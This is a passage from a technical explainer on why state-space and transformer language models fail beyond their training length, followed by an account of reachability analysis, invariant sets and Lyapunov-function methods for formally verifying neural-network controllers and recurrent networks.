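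A model with two numbers in its state and a training horizon of two steps is enough to show this. Suppose that the best first responses are 1 and 0.5. Let W₁ have the rows (0, 1) and (c, 0.5), and let W₂ = (1, 0.5) and W₃ = (1, 0). Then M(0) = 1 and M(1) = 0.5 for every value of c, and the later responses follow

M(i+2) = 0.5·M(i+1) + c·M(i)

| c | Spectral radius of W₁ | M(0) | M(1) | M(2) | M(3) | M(20) | M(100) |
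|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.000001 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 88 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

All three models have the same training loss, and its gradient with respect to c is zero, so gradient descent does not change c. Suppose the correct responses keep halving, so c should be 0. With c = 1, the responses eventually grow by a factor of about 1.28 per step and the state diverges. Computing the spectral radius would reveal this before anyone ran the model. With c = 0.4, the state stays bounded and the model passes any stability test, but it gives far too much weight to old inputs. If the input is always 1, its prediction climbs to 10 instead of 2. Kamber and Parhi count both a diverging error and an error that settles above the lowest achievable level as failures of length generalization.

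In their experiments, the learning rate affected which solution training reached. Gradient descent is a repeated map. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature κ, each update with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηκ, so training can settle there only if κ is at most 2/η. In many networks, the largest curvature rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, which is called the edge of stability. Training with a large learning rate therefore tends to end in flatter minima, which many researchers expect to generalize better.

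Kamber and Parhi found the opposite for sequences longer than those in training. They trained networks with 128 numbers in their state on 4, 8 or 16 steps of a simulated linear system, then ran them for 10,000 steps. All the training losses they compared were within rounding error of the optimum. At learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017, training stayed out of the edge-of-stability regime, and the networks predicted almost as well as the Kalman predictor, which is optimal for this system. Every network that finished training at the edge of stability failed past its training length. Among these, higher learning rates led to larger spectral radii and worse failures. Kamber and Parhi offer a hypothesis for why flatter minima should have larger spectral radii, but no proof.

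It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The simulated system has only four hidden variables, so a state of 128 numbers leaves an unusual amount of freedom. In Mamba, the factor e^(−aΔ) is always below 1, which rules out the growth seen with c = 1 and leaves only bounded failures like the one with c = 0.4. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also observed that raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training made length generalization worse in a small Mamba-2 model, even though this keeps the rate lower for longer. Kamber and Parhi note that large learning rates helped in earlier work on transformers.

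Kamber and Parhi present their result as evidence that the training horizon alone does not determine length generalization. They are right, but their result does not refute the unexplored states hypothesis, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu had already seen models with the same horizon succeed or fail depending on how long they were trained. The accounts are compatible in the two-number model, because the choice of starting states determines which parts of the model's behavior the loss does not constrain, and the optimizer then determines how the model behaves there. For example, if each training window starts from the state in which the previous window of the same sequence ended, the second prediction in the window depends on c, and training can correct it.

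### What flat perplexity leaves out

Kamber and Parhi also tested released Mamba models, all trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, on sequences of 131,072 tokens. Perplexity rose past the training length in every Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 model, and by orders of magnitude in both Mamba-1 models and the Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters. For Mamba-3, published in 2026, average perplexity over the second half of the sequence was only 8% to 12% higher than just before the training length. The test used 256 sequences, so a rise this small may be noise.

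The architecture may not be the only reason. Mamba-3 also had different training data and a third as many training tokens, and longer training can harm length generalization. But the smallest Mamba-3 model was trained on over 500 tokens per parameter, well above the 150 at which the 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model began to fail, so shorter training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A model also needs to remember little to do well on this test. Few documents are 131,072 tokens long, so Kamber and Parhi joined many unrelated ones to reach that length, half of them shorter than about 440 tokens. A model that discarded everything older than a few thousand tokens would score almost as well as one with perfect memory. Flat perplexity on such data is evidence that old text doesn't harm the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model can still use that text.

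For example, Wang and colleagues modified a Mamba-2 model to slow the decay of its state, which cut its average perplexity on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens from 6,606 to 13.0. LongMamba, an existing modification that skips some tokens, had a slightly higher perplexity of 13.7. But LongMamba did better on LongBench, a set of tasks based on long documents, where it scored 13.7, compared with 9.6 for Wang and colleagues' model and 7.1 for the unmodified model.

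Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to what they call semantic aliasing. A state of limited size and precision can take only finitely many distinguishable values, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Eventually, different texts must lead to practically the same state. The argument is valid, but on its own it cannot explain failures at a few thousand tokens. A large Mamba-2 model has more than ten million numbers in its state. Even if each stored only one usable bit, the state could in principle distinguish all texts of up to about 640,000 tokens. The proof also does not show that texts that share a state differ in ways that matter for the task.

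Retrieval tests measure memory more directly. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides a short code in a long text and asks the model to repeat it. *Fixed State, Long Reach* compares three models with about 3 billion parameters and a training horizon of 1,024 tokens. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) uses models that fill in several tokens at a time within a block instead of generating them strictly one by one, and the hybrid has 5 attention layers and 23 Mamba layers. The table gives the percentage of codes recovered:

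| Length relative to training | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 100 | 53 | 38 | 23 | 2 |
| Mamba | 99 | 76 | 32 | 24 | 22 |

At 16 times its training length, Mamba recovered 22% of the hidden codes overall, but 99% of those nearest the end. The codes were hidden at five depths. If all depths count equally, the one nearest the end accounts for about 20 of the 22 points, and Mamba recovered only around 3% of the codes at the other four. At this length, it behaves almost like a model with a short sliding window. Its state is bounded and its processing of recent text is intact, but it has lost most of the older information.

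Changing the initial state in training can improve memory as well as perplexity. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 model with their second kind of noise on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and it recovered a five-digit code from sequences of 256,000 tokens with perfect accuracy. State passing also improved results on BABILong, which requires reasoning over facts scattered through long texts. The gain was more modest in a copying task that required storing far more information. Models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of characters correctly at length 300 without state passing and 47% with it.

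A recurrent model can also lose information that easily fits in its state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave Mamba-2 models a name, then a phonebook, and asked for the matching number. Because the name came first, the models had to store only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

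Yarden and colleagues traced the problem to the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the state. They copied the Δ values for the ten digits of the phone number from a run with the marker into a run without it, and accuracy rose nearly to the level with the marker. Increasing Δ for these digits made accuracy almost perfect. Without the marker, the network takes about ten layers to identify an entry as relevant, and Δ reflects this only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number have already processed it. The state did not diverge in any of these runs and was always large enough for the task.

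### Reconstructing images from too many patches

The models may fail on long text simply because they have too much to remember. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, used a task in which more input should only help. Small Mamba models received random 4×4-pixel patches of a 128×128-pixel drawing of a written character, along with each patch's position, and then had to reconstruct the drawing.

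A model trained on up to 1,024 patches per image produced its best reconstructions when given about 2,000. Near 4,000, quality collapsed and soon became worse than if the model had always predicted the average patch. At that point the patches have covered a typical pixel about four times, so later ones add little new information. Networks of every depth collapsed at around four times the training length, and changing the size of the state had no consistent effect. Asking the model to reconstruct more patches than in training did much less harm, and performance broke down only at about 16 times the training number. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that these requests are easier to process because they add no new information to the state.

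Training length also affected how quickly a model replaced old information. Rathjens and colleagues gave two models one image and then another, each as 16,384 patches. Halfway through the second image, the model with a training maximum of 1,024 patches reconstructed only that image, while the model with a maximum of 4,096 still showed traces of the first. The model that forgot faster also broke down at shorter lengths, so fast merging of trajectories does not guarantee length generalization. Each model seems to have learned an update speed that suited its training lengths.

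Starting the input with a token that gave the sequence length improved the model's performance within its training range but made it generalize worse beyond that range. The token presumably let the model fit its behavior even more closely to the lengths it was trained on.

### Transformers also overfit to length

Past its training length, a transformer has to handle positions that did not occur in training, and its attention has to select from more tokens, but it has no fixed-size state that could fill up. How much this matters depends on the task. In the image experiment, transformers did not collapse when given far more patches than in training, probably because every patch position had already appeared in training. In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026), models learned to predict the outputs of unknown linear systems from 30-step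 sequences. On 50-step sequences, the error of a transformer based on GPT-2 rose clearly, while that of a Mamba-like model stayed comparatively stable.

Unfamiliar positions are only part of the problem for transformers. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter transformer on 2,000-token sequences and tested it on longer ones throughout training. As with recurrent models, performance on long sequences first improved and then declined. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 of about 80,000 steps. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, and the score on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, was 55% higher. By the end of training, that score had fallen to almost half its peak.

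Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, greatly reduced the decline, but its position in the network mattered. Dropout usually comes before normalization, where it makes the next layer's average input different in training than in normal use. Vasylenko and colleagues removed this difference by moving dropout to just after normalization.

They then applied it to SmolLM3, a released transformer with 3 billion parameters and a training length of 4,000 tokens at the stage they used. They first limited the layers that use position encodings to a window of that length, so that these layers never had to handle unfamiliar distances. The model still recovered no needles at 8,000 tokens. After further training with dropout, still on 4,000-token sequences, it recovered every needle at up to 256,000 tokens. Its overall RULER score, however, was 74 at 4,000 tokens, down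 from 83 before the change, and fell to 51 at 8,000 and 26 at 32,000. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, dropout raised needle retrieval from 0 to 100% at 16,000 tokens, but only to 23% at 32,000.

Dropout may help for the same reason as noisy initial states, because it exposes each layer to a wider range of inputs during training. The harm from weight decay is harder to explain with a simple stability argument. Smaller weights usually make a layer magnify disturbances less, although normalization can cancel this effect. If magnified disturbances were the main cause of these failures, weight decay should have helped.

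## Computing every reachable state, and why long horizons defeat it

Tests like those on Mamba follow particular runs, so they can miss a run that fails. Reachability analysis covers all permitted runs at once by starting from a set of possible states and computing every state the system could occupy after one step, after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden region, the system avoids that region for as many steps as the analysis covers.

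Let R(0) be the set of permitted starts and X the set of permitted inputs. Then

R(t+1) = all values of F(s, x) with s in R(t) and x in X

In a neural network, the exact sets soon break up into too many pieces to store. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the forbidden region, neither does the true set. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach any of the states in the overlap.

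### Bounding one step

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show how the bounds work. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let

F(s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 0.5)

This rule leaves values between 0 and 0.5 unchanged and clips everything else to that range. If s starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the true reachable set after one step is the interval from 0 to 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that the next state never exceeds 0.6.

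The method that needs the least computation gives each neuron its own interval. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the method bounds their difference between −0.5 and 1, which is too wide for the proof. The upper limit of 1 comes from combining s = 1 in the first neuron with s below 0.5 in the second, although both neurons receive the same s.

Linear bounds avoid part of this error by keeping s in the formula. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

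α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Here the first neuron is at most (s + 1)/2, and with α = 0.5 the second is at least 0.5·(s − 0.5). When we subtract, s cancels and leaves F(s) ≤ 0.75. A similar calculation gives a lower limit of −0.25. The enclosure has shrunk by a third, but 0.75 is still above 0.6.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the starting interval at 0. For s between −1 and 0, both neurons output zero. For s between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs exactly s, and only the second neuron's output is uncertain. With α = 1, this gives F(s) ≤ s − (s − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof.

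*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN applies the same ideas to large networks. The verifier starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the input remains. One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

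α,β-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample by gradient descent first, then tries linear bounds on the whole box of starting states. If neither settles the question, it cuts the box in half, bounds each half, and keeps cutting any piece whose bounds don't prove the property. It can cut the longest side or the side along which the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time. The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Timeouts are likely for high-dimensional boxes because halving every side of a 12-dimensional box once gives 4,096 pieces, and halving every side again gives about 17 million.

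To cover more steps, a tool can take the enclosing box as the next starting set and repeat the calculation. Any excess in the box then becomes part of that starting set.

### A box that grows around a set that doesn't

Even without any neurons, this repetition can ruin the result. Suppose that each step rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees around the origin, and that the possible starting states fill a square of side 1 centered on the origin. After one step, the states the system can actually reach form the same square, standing on one corner. The method encloses that square in the smallest upright box, which has sides of length √2, and treats the whole box as reachable, including corners that the system never visits. At the next step, it rotates this box and encloses it in a larger one.

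The box widens by a factor of √2 at every step, which makes it 1,024 times as wide after 20 steps. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. It also defeats the analysis of systems that are clearly stable, for example if each step also shrinks the state by 10%:

| Steps | Rotation only: true side | Rotation only: box side | With 10% shrinking: true side | With 10% shrinking: box side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
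| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.9 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 0.35 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.12 | 124 |

The earlier error recursion explains the growth. An upright box's size depends on the largest coordinate, which a 45-degree rotation can increase by a factor of √2 even though it doesn't change a vector's length. So λ in the recursion is √2, or about 1.27 once the shrinking is included. Every box in the table is a valid enclosure, but the later ones are too large to be useful.

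In this example, the problem disappears if the tool draws a box only after every second step, because two rotations make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself. It also disappears if the tool uses a shape that can turn with the system, such as a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points obtained by starting at a center and adding several vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so the tool can represent the result exactly.

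ReLU neurons, however, bend a set wherever their input changes sign. A tool can record each bend, which keeps lengthening the set's description, or it can enclose the bent set in a simpler shape, which keeps enlarging the enclosure.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) criticize set-based methods for this looseness. They solve an equation instead of propagating shapes. Its solution gives, for each state, the smallest safety margin that will occur before the horizon ends under the worst possible disturbances. States with a positive margin are safe. When a neural-network controller is too complex to treat exactly, they put a box around its possible outputs, which brings back some looseness. The horizon is still finite, and solvers usually store the margin on a grid. With 100 grid points per state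 variable, four variables need 100 million points and twelve need 10²⁴.

### Four methods for recurrent networks

Recurrent networks carry errors in the bounds forward along with the hidden state. Researchers have tried at least four ways of dealing with this.

Like backpropagation through time, unrolling treats a run as one deep feed-forward network with a copy of the recurrent network for each step, so a 100-step run produces a network about 100 times as large as the original. The conversion is exact, so any feed-forward verifier can check the result. But verifying feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete, and known exact methods can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

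*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids making a copy of the network for each step. Its method guesses a formula that limits the memory at every step and proves the guess by induction. In the paper's example, a single unit follows v(t) = ReLU(v(t−1) + x(t)), starts at zero and receives inputs between −3 and 3. The guess is v(t) ≤ 3t. It holds at the start, and if it holds at one step, the next value is at most 3t + 3 = 3(t + 1). So v cannot reach 16 within five steps. The verifier only has to check one copy of the network, with t as an extra input. The tool loosens a guess that is false and tightens one that is true but too weak for the desired conclusion.

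On a small speaker-recognition network, this method settled a 180-step question in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks of about 220 neurons, Jacoby and colleagues tried to prove that small changes to the input could not make the network prefer the runner-up speaker over its original choice. They succeeded in 67% of 2,850 cases, with horizons of 2 to 20 steps. The other cases remained undecided, and proofs became rarer as the horizon grew. The formulas allow the memory to grow in proportion to t, but the actual values usually grew much more slowly, so the bounds became looser with every step.

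Another option is the star set, which is a center plus a combination of vectors whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Tools push it through the network one step at a time, without unrolling. To stay exact, they must split the set whenever a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, so in the worst case the number of sets doubles with each such neuron. Tools can avoid splitting by using linear bounds on the neuron instead, but the resulting set is looser.

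*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes. These have ordinary generators, whose coefficients range from −1 to 1, and binary generators, whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1. Each binary generator can encode whether a neuron's input is above or below zero, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent many separate pieces.

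Their test system is two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 memory units predicts how the carts move, and another with 8 units controls them. Zhang and Xu computed the exact reachable sets up to step 5, with each step lasting a tenth of a second. The number of uncertain neurons, those whose input could have either sign, was 3 at step 2, 5 at step 3, 6 at step 4 and 9 at step 5. Each uncertain neuron adds 4 ordinary generators, 1 binary generator and 3 equations to the description. By step 5, they have added 36 ordinary generators, 9 binary generators and 27 equations to the description of the starting set.

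This growth is linear in the number of uncertain neurons, but the work of checking whether the set touches a forbidden region can grow exponentially, because a solver may have to consider every combination of binary values. Nine binary generators allow 512 combinations. If the number of uncertain neurons kept rising by two per step, it would reach about 200 after 100 steps, or ten seconds of motion, allowing around 10⁶⁰ combinations. Solvers can usually discard most combinations without checking them one by one, but nothing guarantees this.

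Zhang and Xu also allow a looser calculation that takes less computing. The user chooses how many uncertain neurons to represent exactly, and the method replaces the others with linear bounds, starting with those for which the bounds are tightest. The exact version can also run backward from a forbidden region to identify the starting states that lead there, so a failed proof yields concrete unsafe runs. But the sets are exact only for the two trained networks. If the first network mispredicts the real carts, they can leave the sets.

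In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) measured how much harder proofs become as sequences lengthen. They fed images to recurrent networks piece by piece and increased the permitted disturbance until ordinary linear bounds could no longer prove that the predicted label would stay the same. They then tried to complete the proof by splitting the ranges of a few influential neurons, starting with the earliest because these affect all later bounds. For a network with 64 tanh units, this completed 30 of 50 proofs on sequences of 8 steps, 15 on 12 steps, 11 on 24 and 4 on 32. More splitting would probably have completed more proofs, but the computation it requires grows exponentially in the worst case.

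### What current tools can verify

The annual ARCH-COMP competition gives the best overview of what tools can do with neural networks in closed loops. Its neural-network problems combine known equations of motion with a feed-forward controller that updates its commands at fixed intervals. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for four tools on 12 problems with 2 to 12 state variables. The table covers six of these problems and three of the tools. It omits the fourth, immrax, because immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, while CORA and JuliaReach use kinds of zonotope to enclose the controller's outputs.

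| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller starting set only |
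| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | smaller starting set only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | smaller starting set only, 227 s | no proof | no proof |

A result for a "smaller starting set" can cover only a tiny fraction of the original set. For the cart-pole, CORA's developers shortened each side of the starting box to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needed a box 100 times smaller in each of six directions, or a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach kept the full quadrotor box but had to split it into 1,024 pieces.

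The number of state variables does not predict difficulty well. The quadrotor has three times as many as the docking spacecraft, yet two tools solved the quadrotor problem. In the docking problem, simulated runs look stable while CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", much like the box around the rotating square. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this growth to the nonlinear safety requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. This cannot be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft meets the same requirement after the tool's developers halved the range of starting velocities.

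Training can make a much larger difference. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the robust one was trained on sets of inputs instead of individual points. CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the standard one. Developers who want a proof may therefore do better to train controllers with verification in mind from the start than to wait for faster verifiers.

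Progress on the hardest problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 problems with five tools, and the four that returned in 2026 solved almost the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons, while a large Mamba-2 model's state has millions of values.

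### Why no algorithm settles every case

Faster computers would extend these horizons, but they would not provide a method that decides stability for every network. The best-known obstacle concerns saturated linear systems, which follow

s(t+1) = clip(A·s(t))

where A is a matrix of fractions and "clip" limits every component to the range from −1 to 1. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) recounts a theorem by Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis: no algorithm can take an arbitrary A and always correctly answer whether the system is globally asymptotically stable. This property means that every start leads to zero and that small disturbances stay small. The difficulty comes from the clipping, since for a purely linear system one only has to check that the spectral radius of A is below 1.

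Proofs of such results usually show that these systems can simulate a computer. The state encodes the computer's memory, and each step of the map carries out one step of a program. A general test for stability could then determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

The theorem also applies to recurrent networks, because a saturated linear system is a small recurrent network without inputs. Two ReLU neurons can do the clipping: clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. Korda reached a similar conclusion for linear machines with ReLU controllers, and the 2026 paper extends it to model predictive control, in which a controller computes a new optimal plan at every step.

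The theorem concerns all matrices and an unlimited number of steps, so it does not rule out proving that a particular network is stable. If the operator norm of A is below 1, for example, the state shrinks at every step, because clipping never makes a vector longer. The theorem also does not apply to a fixed horizon. Over 50 steps, a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, and a program can in principle check them all. A real computer can store only finitely many states, so a program could in principle settle the question even for unlimited steps, but 12 numbers of 32 bits each already allow about 10¹¹⁵ states.

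Narrower classes of systems can also be easier to analyze, though not always. According to the survey *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (2022), some questions about purely linear systems can be decided by an algorithm, while others depend on problems that have long been open. One such problem, the Skolem problem, is to decide whether a sequence generated by a linear recurrence ever contains a zero.

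### One set for every horizon

A proof for all time does not have to follow the system step by step. It is enough to find one set S such that:

- S contains every permitted start.
- From any state in S, every permitted input leads to another state in S.
- S contains no forbidden state.

S is then forward invariant, so the system is safe over every horizon, and the verifier only has to check one step.

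For the rotating square, a disc of radius 0.71 contains the square, and rotation maps the disc onto itself, so no state ever gets farther than 0.71 from the center. Repeated boxing gives a bound about 1,000 times as wide after 20 steps, and the bound keeps growing.

Loose bounds can be good enough here because the looseness no longer accumulates. In the clipping example, plain intervals placed the next state between −0.5 and 1, which is inside the starting range of −1 to 1, so the state can never leave that range. A step-by-step calculation can also prove a bound for all time. If the enclosure after, say, eight steps fits inside the starting set, the first eight enclosures together contain every later state.

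The hard part is finding S. Jacoby and colleagues note that finding suitable invariants is undecidable in general, so they search only among simple formulas. Some systems have no bounded invariant set. In Jacoby and colleagues' one-unit example, a constant input of 3 raises the memory by 3 at every step, so any valid bound must grow with time.

An invariant set can be easy to find even for a huge state if the system has a suitable structure. For example, the range from −M to M given earlier for Mamba's state works even with millions of components, because each component has its own bound.

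For systems whose components interact, the most useful invariant sets are often curved, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues handle curved sets by adding a logical condition to the check. Let S be the set of states where some function V, usually a Lyapunov function, is at most ρ. The verifier takes a box around S and checks that every state s in the box either is outside S, because V(s) > ρ, or leads to a next state that is still in the box and has V at most ρ. This check does not depend on the number of steps, but it must cover the whole box, so the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

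## Lyapunov functions: proving that a system stays near a target

A forward invariant set keeps the state inside it but does not determine where in the set the state ends up. A Lyapunov function can show both that the state stays in a set and where it ends up. It assigns each state a number that falls at every step and is zero only at a target. A ball rolling in a bowl similarly loses energy until it rests at the bottom, so we can predict where it will stop without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function allows the same kind of prediction for less familiar systems.

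### The theorem and its proof

Let s* be the target, and let S be a closed, bounded, forward invariant set that contains it. Suppose that a continuous function V meets two conditions on S:

- V(s*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other state s.
- V(F(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(s) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

Then every trajectory that starts in S converges to s*.

The proof uses the fact that the trajectory never leaves S. The second condition therefore applies at every step, so V(s(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)^t·V(s(0)), and the right side shrinks to zero. For any small ball around the target, V has a positive minimum m on the part of S outside the ball. Once V falls below m, the state must be inside the ball, and it stays there because V never rises. The ball can be as small as we like, so the state converges to the target.

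In the system x(t+1) = 1.2·y(t), y(t+1) = 0.4·x(t), one step can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.2, so the earlier error recursion, with λ = 1.2, gives a bound that grows exponentially. But each step changes V = x² + 4y² to 0.64x² + 1.44y², which is at most 0.64 times its old value. V therefore converges to zero, and the system is stable.

The proof would fail if S were not forward invariant. Suppose an engineer knows the rule only for the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. V falls from every point in the square except the target. But from (0, 1) the system moves to (1.2, 0), which is outside the square. V has dropped from 4 to 1.44, but the system may follow a different rule there, and V may rise again. The level set V ≤ 1, an ellipse inside the square, avoids this problem. From any point in the ellipse, the next value of V is at most 0.64, so the next state is in the ellipse too.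 The proof then covers only the ellipse, which is 39% of the square.

A learned V can have level sets of almost any shape. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) computes the lowest value of V in a border around the checked box, wide enough that no single step from the box can jump past it. A trajectory that starts in the box with V below this value cannot leave, because V would have to rise.

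The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. A certified level set is usually only part of this region. In the example, if the same rule holds everywhere, the region of attraction is the whole plane.

### Bounded disturbances

Real systems rarely follow their rule exactly. Suppose that a disturbance can add at most v to V at each step:

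V(t+1) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(t) + v

If V(t) is at most ρ, then V(t+1) is at most ρ − κρ + v. If v/κ ≤ ρ, this bound is at most ρ, so the state never leaves the set V ≤ ρ. In their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues state this as a theorem whose conditions the verifier can check.

With κ = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the smallest such ρ is 0.5. At V = 0.5, the pull toward the target removes at least 0.05 and the disturbance adds at most 0.05, so V stays at or below 0.5 for any number of steps. If the system starts at V = 2 and the inequality holds there too, V is at most 1.02 after 10 steps and 0.51 after 50.

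The inequality must hold on the whole set V ≤ ρ, which can be hard to achieve. If the engineer could verify it only up to V = 0.4, one step could take V to 0.41, outside the verified region, and there would be no long-run guarantee. A weaker pull also requires a larger verified region. With κ = 0.01, ρ would have to be at least 5.

Input-to-state stability generalizes this result. A system has this property if, for every start and every bounded disturbance,

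distance from target at step t ≤ β(initial distance, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

β shrinks to zero as t grows, and γ is zero without disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. The effect of the initial state therefore fades, and small disturbances have small lasting effects. The inequality for V has the same form, with (1 − κ)^t·V(0) as the first term and v/κ as the second. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves a more limited property, uniform ultimate boundedness. If the disturbance stays within one given limit, the state eventually comes within a fixed distance of the target and stays there.

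### Learning a Lyapunov function and checking it

Mathematicians have proved that many kinds of stable systems have Lyapunov functions, but the proofs usually do not show how to construct one. For a linear system, solving a matrix equation produces one. For nonlinear systems, many researchers now train a neural network to serve as V, often together with a second network that controls the system. The training method does not need a guarantee, because the stability proof depends only on checking afterward that V meets the Lyapunov conditions.

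Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure is typical:

1. Train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller calculated from a linear approximation of the system.
2. Train V for this controller, with a penalty at every sampled state where V fails to fall by a chosen margin.
3. Search for counterexamples by moving sampled states in whichever direction makes V rise most over the next step. Add the violations to the training data and train both networks together.
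4. Give both networks to a formal verifier. If it finds counterexamples, add them to the data and return to step 3.

A network can be designed so that the verifier has less to check. In one design they tested, V(s) is half the squared distance between G(s) and G(0), where the target is 0 and G is a network that never shrinks or stretches distances by more than fixed factors. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else whatever its weights are, so the verifier only has to check that it falls. On a simulated pendulum, all five training runs with this design passed at the first attempt, while the other neural designs needed five to nine rounds on average. The certified region covered 23% of the training box, and verifying further rings around the box, without retraining, made the region about six times as large. A run took a little over four minutes on average, for networks with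 342 and 177 parameters. On a path-following task, however, a plain quadratic V had more than twice the certified area of the best neural design, so more flexible functions do not always give larger certified regions.

Step 4 is necessary because a function can pass many tests without being a valid Lyapunov function. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains controllers in two stages, the second of which removes counterexamples. In every run on a simulated cart-pole, all sampled trajectories converged after the first stage, but a gradient search still found states that violated the conditions on V. The controller may already have been stable, but V did not prove it. Even after the second stage, only a formal check could rule out violations that the search had missed.

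The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes an alternative called certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training loss. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this produced networks that the verifier could check five times as fast as networks trained on counterexamples.

Most of these proofs leave out a small neighborhood of the target. V changes very little there, so small errors in the bounds can make it unclear whether V falls. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their check therefore does not establish convergence to the target itself. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead leave out a small level set and prove that trajectories enter it and never leave, which should be good enough for most physical tasks.

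### How large a system can be

The table shows what these methods have verified. The times for Wei and colleagues cover only the check that V falls, which is by far the slowest part of the proof for the larger systems.

| System | State variables | Source | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Wei and colleagues | 72% of the box | 0.7 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | Wei and colleagues | 40% of the box | 1.3 s |
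| Cart-pole | 4 | Wei and colleagues | 5% of the box | 13 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Li, Zhong and colleagues | Much larger volume | 21 hours |
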